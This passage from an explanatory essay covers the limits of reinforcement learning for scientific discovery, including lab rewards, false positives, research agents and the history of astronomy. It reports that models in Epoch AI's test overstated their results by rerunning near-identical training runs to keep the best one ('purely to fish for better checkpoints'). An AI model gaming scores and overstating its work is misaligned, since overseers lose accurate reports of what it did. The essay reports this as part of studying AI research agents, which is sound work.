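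Ordered and disordered versions of a crystal are easy to confuse because they can contain the same elements in the same proportions, and ordering often adds only a few weak diffraction peaks. The stability calculations also made the mistake more likely because they leave out heat, which favours disorder. A furnace at several hundred degrees may well produce the disordered version of a crystal that the calculations predict will be ordered.

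In their *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues conceded part of this, acknowledging the concerns about both the structures and their novelty. They analysed the patterns again by hand, and other scientists reviewed the new analysis. The correction counts 40 reported successes instead of 41. The team concluded that the system had reached the right conclusion for 36 of them and that the evidence for the other four was inconclusive. "Novel" now meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, and not necessarily new to science, so the team gave up much of its claim to have discovered new materials.

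Suppose the A-Lab's software had supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. By the authors' own count, it was right at least nine times out of ten about whether the lab had made the target. But if the rewards were meant to encourage new materials, many would have gone to rediscoveries. Diffraction cannot measure novelty, so somebody has to search the literature and decide whether a disordered version of a known compound counts as a different material.

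In *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026), Yadav, Cheng and Doucet still call phase identification a major bottleneck for autonomous discovery. Meanwhile, A-Lab researchers have automated more of the planning. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of the laboratory that keeps its samples away from air. An AI agent there designs experiments by proposing explanations for earlier results and drawing general rules from them.

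### When most rewarded proposals are wrong

Even an accurate test can produce more false positives than true positives when success is rare. In another invented example, a model proposes 1,000 materials, and 1% of them, or 10, work. The laboratory's test passes 90% of the materials that work, or 9, and wrongly passes 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of the roughly 59 rewarded proposals work, about 15%.

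Repeating the experiment helps if the errors are independent. About 8 of the 9 real successes pass again, but only 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones do, so about 77% of the proposals that pass twice are real. The repeats require only 59 extra experiments.

But the errors in the A-Lab dispute would probably recur, because software that mistakes a disordered compound for an ordered one is likely to make the same mistake with a second sample. If all 50 false positives pass again, the real share stays at about 14%. The laboratory would need a different kind of check, such as another instrument or an expert who knows what the software tends to miss.

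Random errors do less damage to training than to a list of discoveries. In the example, a material that works is 18 times as likely to earn a reward as one that does not, so over enough attempts the training still favours the right proposals. But GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success in a group, even a false one. If all eight proposals in a group are failures, there is about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95^8) that the test wrongly passes at least one, and training would then push the model toward a material that doesn't work. These pushes would largely cancel out over a million attempts, but a laboratory that can run only a few thousand has much less protection from them.

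### Learning from results that arrive late

Solid-state chemistry is also slow. *Future Labs*, a set of slides from the A-Lab's Nathan Szymanski, gives an example that requires 24 hours at 800 °C and reports that the first experiments on a target often yield none of the target material. A laboratory may still finish hundreds of samples a day by heating many at once, but each result takes just as long.

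The wait creates a problem for the algorithm. While the samples are in the furnace, the company could leave its processors idle or go on training the model with other results. If training continues, the model that receives the reward is no longer quite the model that made the proposal. The usual correction multiplies each attempt's effect by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a)},$$

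where $\pi_{\text{then}}(a)$ is the probability the old model gave to output $a$ and $\pi_{\text{now}}(a)$ the probability the current model gives it. If the probability has fallen from 2% to 1%, the attempt counts half as much. As the two models drift apart, a few attempts can end up with very large weights and most with almost none. The laboratory has still paid for all of them.

Agarwal expects scientific training to need software that can learn from such out-of-date attempts, and algorithms that learn more from each experiment. A neural network can estimate a material's properties within minutes, a simulation may take minutes or hours, and a laboratory test takes many hours. One approach would combine these rewards, using the faster methods to score most proposals and testing only a few in the laboratory. That would require fewer experiments, but it would bring back the errors of computed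 rewards, and the laboratory may never test a material that the neural network wrongly rejects.

### Improving the proposals without retraining the model

A model can also use laboratory results without changing its parameters. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with automated laboratories, reported an experiment on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. Over six rounds the companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein to 40% below that of the previous best method.

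The results changed GPT-5's next proposals but not its weights, so this was a closed loop between a model and a laboratory, but not reinforcement learning in the sense used here. It may make better use of scarce experiments than reinforcement learning, which reduces each experiment to a score. A model that reads the full results can detect that every mixture with too much of one ingredient failed and avoid that ingredient in the next round. But the model does not retain what it learned unless someone saves the results or later trains it on them.

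The protein experiment also had advantages that a search for superconductors lacks. Robots can run hundreds of tiny liquid reactions on a single plate, and the amount of protein is easy to measure. The target was a number that could improve gradually, so even a mediocre mixture gave useful information. But the demonstration used only one protein, and a recipe that works well for one may work less well for others.

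In materials science too, it is unclear how far the lessons carry over. According to Contrary Research, Periodic's founders told interviewers that they do not know how well training on superconductors will help with magnets, let alone with more distant subjects such as fluid mechanics. Lila Sciences, which has raised about $550 million, covers a broader range of fields, with automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials. The US Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission, which includes work on robotic laboratories, in late 2025. The programme has grown to nearly 300 projects and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* news page.

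### How much experiments limit the speed-up

Suppose AI makes part of a research project $a$ times faster, while a share $s$ of the original time cannot be shortened. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/a}.$$

If 30% of a project's time goes on experiments that can't be sped up, making everything else ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 2.7. Making everything else a hundred times faster raises this only to about 3.3, which is roughly the limit (1/0.3) even if everything else took no time.

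Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what people do well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. In a related argument for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett pointed out that much of a researcher's job is not abstract reasoning, so an AI that could automate the whole job could also do a great deal of other work. They therefore expected most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary jobs, not from research.

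In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepted that experiments impose limits, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments must wait for the results of others. But he expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because a more intelligent researcher can find ways around such limits, for example by designing better experiments or inventing better instruments.

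By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if less than a tenth of today's research time is impossible to shorten. So the disagreement is largely about whether $s$ is fixed. It isn't fixed for every project. If a model's better guesses cut syntheses from 20 to 2, most of the furnace time disappears too. A test of whether a battery lasts ten years is harder to shorten, unless someone finds an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome.

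Analysis can be slower than the experiments at first. Soon after Periodic had a small laboratory running, its scientists told Fedus that they could not make sense of all the data and needed help. A model such as Neon can speed up the analysis, but the scientists will then spend a larger share of their time waiting for the furnace.

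## Discoveries with no ready score: research agents and new theories

A new explanation of how bacteria exchange genes, or a new theory of gravity, cannot be measured the way a laboratory measures a material it has made. AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, already propose such explanations, but someone still has to decide which ones are good.

### Google's co-scientist

In February 2025 Google introduced the AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist describes a research problem in ordinary language, and the system works on it in a repeated cycle.

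1. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses.
2. A second agent reviews them for errors and lack of novelty.
3. A third compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate between experts, and picks a winner each time.
4. Other agents combine and modify the leading hypotheses, which then enter the next round.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

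$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the comparison, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. A hypothesis rated 200 points above its rival should win about 76% of the time, so a win raises its rating much less than a loss lowers it. A language model decides every contest, so a high rating shows that the model preferred the idea to its rivals, but not that the idea is true. The ratings also don't change the model's parameters, so this is a search for better ideas and not reinforcement learning.

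Testing whether the top-ranked ideas are right can take decades. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, avoided this delay by asking a question that biologists had already answered but not yet published. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces can build their own protein shell but need a tail to get into a new cell. The team found that the pieces take tails from viruses, and that different tails let them enter different species.

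Within two days the co-scientist returned five explanations, with the team's own answer ranked first. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google had no access to Penadés's computer, but he was so surprised that he emailed the company to ask whether it did.

The dispute is over how much information the system already had. Horizons' *Large language models* reports that the system received the research question, the introduction to the unpublished paper and the list of references. It also had a 2023 paper by the same team showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The biologists then thought the tails came only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the DNA could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that all the parts of the answer were already published, in different places. Maria Liakata, a professor of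 natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the study "more of a showcase".

So the remaining step was small, although the people closest to the problem had taken years to make it. The judges had the experimental results, so they were unusually well placed to confirm that the answer was correct. But the test covered only one question, and its design cannot be used on a problem nobody has solved.

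A second test did use new experiments. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two and the co-scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the co-scientist's blocked the scarring. The sample is very small, and if two of the five drugs work, there is a 3 in 10 chance that random selection would put both among the co-scientist's three.

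Google published the system in *Nature* in May 2026 and connected it to laboratory equipment in August. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) had it design a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. Using this design, a partly automated reactor produced a layered material with "key structural similarities" to the target. As the A-Lab dispute showed, such similarities are weaker evidence that the target was made than identifying the material's structure would be.

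### An enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic's best-known result in biology also led to a dispute about prior knowledge. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), nobody knew in early October what the system does. A database search can find genes that look unlike any known system, but biologists need experiments to learn what the enzymes do and whether they are useful.

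Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

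If the two findings are the same, the discovery is more believable but less original, and it is unclear how much the agents contributed. A novelty score based on published papers would have given the agents full credit, because the Copenhagen work was not in any paper.

### Machine learning as a test with cheap experiments

Machine learning experiments run on computers and often produce a numerical result within hours. If agents still fail to do original research in this field, slow laboratory work cannot be the only obstacle.

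Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, made an early attempt with *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system that generated ideas, ran experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them. Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated it independently in 2025 and found that 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors and that it presented well-known ideas as new.

The developers later submitted three papers by an improved version to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one passed the first round of review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%. At that rate, three typical submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), so although the result was a milestone for automation, it is weak evidence of the quality of the science.

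By 2026, coding was no longer the main obstacle for research agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors reviewed the resulting papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

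The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments and kept what was left. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all of the same failures.

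Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested a narrower, measurable kind of originality. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better training technique. Their results were compared with those of a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Sol seems to have developed it by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

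Both models overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average by chance alone. A reward based on the best score would teach a model to do more of this.

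Newer models' training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing that method without attribution, but it still did not fully match the original, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached a much more favourable result. They gave models eight problems in AI research and measured how well they chose experiments, while a separate agent wrote all the code. Their measure is the compute multiplier,

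$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)},$$

where $C(s)$ is the computing time needed to reach a score $s$. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, $M$ is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best of at least two human experts on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Part of the difference is the models' age. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of only about 0.84, with wide uncertainty. The larger difference is that *TasteVal* gave the model a problem and a fast, accurate score, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when an approach had failed. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts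 used for comparison had seen the score.

Good scores on these problems also required little invention. The team had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, and 72% combined known methods. Forty hours on one processor is enough time to combine methods well, and a model that does so faster than an expert is very useful. Epoch AI's test required something closer to a new component. A model could therefore beat experts at choosing the next experiment and still fail to invent a method or write a good paper.

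### When the better theory scores worse

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, argues that the deepest kind of discovery has no usable score. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, published in 2026 after an interview with the physicist Michael Nielsen, Patel uses examples from the history of astronomy.

In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. Ptolemy's much older system, with the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets more accurately. Copernicus's system was also no simpler. Ptolemy had planets move at a steady rate as seen from a point away from the centre of their circles. Copernicus rejected this device on philosophical grounds and had to add extra small circles to replace it.

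The new system did explain naturally why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and implied that Venus should have phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, also implied both. Patel notes that astronomers did not measure the yearly shift in the stars' positions caused by the Earth's motion until 1838. James Bradley had found other direct evidence of that motion by 1729, but that was still 186 years after Copernicus's book.

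If a model in 1543 had been trained with rewards for fitting the astronomical tables, Ptolemy's system would have scored above Copernicus's, and training would have made proposals like Copernicus's rarer. The gains in accuracy came decades later, when Kepler and Newton built on Copernicus's idea.

Patel's second example is about what to do when a theory fails. In the 1840s Uranus was not following the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's laws either, turning 43 arcseconds more per century than they predicted. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

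The claim that Neptune existed was easy to score, because anyone with a good telescope could look. It was harder to decide whether to keep Newton's theory and add a planet or to look for a new theory. A reward for finding Neptune would have made a model more likely to propose Vulcan. Failing to find Vulcan would not have settled the matter either, because a Newtonian could reasonably have blamed a weak telescope or a cloud of dust. Training on many such cases might teach a model when to give up on a theory, but there are few in the history of science, and each took decades to resolve.

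Patel concludes that science needs people who defend unpopular ideas for years against the apparent evidence. In 1815 William Prout proposed that atomic weights are whole numbers. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute this. Nearly a century later, chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, each with a weight close to a whole number. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce this kind of persistence because it makes a model's attempts less varied.

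The argument applies to changes of theory, which are a small part of science. Most scientists work within a theory and ask questions that an experiment can answer, such as whether a drug blocks scarring. A reader commenting on the essay argued more generally that "science is the discipline of editing the objective". On that view, the delay is a smaller problem than scientists' continual changes to what they count as success.

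### Asking the question

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, raised a related objection in a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*. Developers train and test models on questions that other people have asked, which produces something like an excellent student. Wolf argues that breakthroughs come from people who ask questions nobody else has thought of and doubt what their teachers told them.

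Recent tests partly support this. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with researchers' published papers in the same areas of computer science. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a field would take, but worse at turning them into the specific approaches researchers went on to use. Because that benchmark rewards agreement with other researchers, it would also give low scores to correct ideas that the field had not yet taken up.

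Two well-known critics of language models make broader claims. Yann LeCun, who later left Meta to work on a different kind of AI, said in March 2025 that larger language models would retrieve answers but not invent solutions to new problems. That claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in June 2025 that neural networks tend to fail on problems unlike their training data, which fits the controlled experiments on RLVR better.

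### Rubrics, novelty and the science of 1911

If no program can check an answer, a language model can mark it against a list of criteria, as a teacher marks an essay. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such marks for reinforcement learning. In the simplest version the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a medical answer should name the right condition (weight 5), tell the patient when to seek urgent help (3) and explain the treatment (2). An answer that does everything except mention urgent help earns 7/10, or 0.7.

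The best version of the method achieved relative gains over training on a judge's single overall rating of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These gains show that a language model is a more useful judge of answers when it has criteria. In both benchmarks, though, experts could say beforehand what a good answer contains.

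Judging research is harder. Anthropic tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, after experienced researchers had chosen the better proposal in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The company estimates that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time, so even a model that perfectly copied a human judge would give a noisy reward.

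Kirgis and colleagues saw more promise in AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults the human experts later found. If models are better at recognising bad research than at avoiding producing it, reinforcement learning could use the reviews as rewards. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight, a tendency that training against a lenient judge would strengthen.

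Rubrics also preserve the standards of whoever writes them. A rubric written by astronomers in 1600 might well have required planets to move in circles, as both Ptolemy and Copernicus had assumed. Such a rubric would have penalized Kepler's ellipses, which finally made the Sun-centred system accurate.

Another approach is to stop rewarding progress toward a goal. Lila Sciences, the company with automated laboratories, has a separate team for open-ended search under Ken Stanley, who developed an algorithm called novelty search with Joel Lehman. The algorithm rewards a result for being unlike earlier ones. Its score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar results so far,

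$$\nu(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i).$$

In 2011, Lehman and Stanley tested simulated robots on finding the exit of a difficult maze. When the robots were scored on closeness to the exit, they kept going into dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. With novelty as the score instead, 39 succeeded. The maze resembles Copernicus's position because the way to the exit first leads away from it. But a maze is small enough to explore, and the researchers knew what the exit looked like. Most novel chemical recipes are useless, and a laboratory cannot try them all. Somebody also has to choose the distance $d$, and so decide which differences matter.

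Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed testing for the most ambitious kind of discovery by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *The Free Press Journal* reported the proposal in October 2026. Success would be strong evidence against Wolf, provided no later physics had leaked into the training data. But like the bacterial gene-transfer test, this test relies on judges who already know the answer.

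Mercury's orbit shows how hard it would have been to judge a new theory of gravity in 1911. General relativity accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds exactly, so a program could have rewarded it at once. But Asaph Hall had already matched Mercury's orbit in 1894 by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to about 2.00000016. Better calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled this out. Hugo von Seeliger proposed in 1906 that dust near the Sun was pulling on Mercury, which still fitted the data, and many astronomers accepted it. Relativity also predicted how much the Sun would bend passing starlight, but astronomers could not measure this until the eclipse of 1919.
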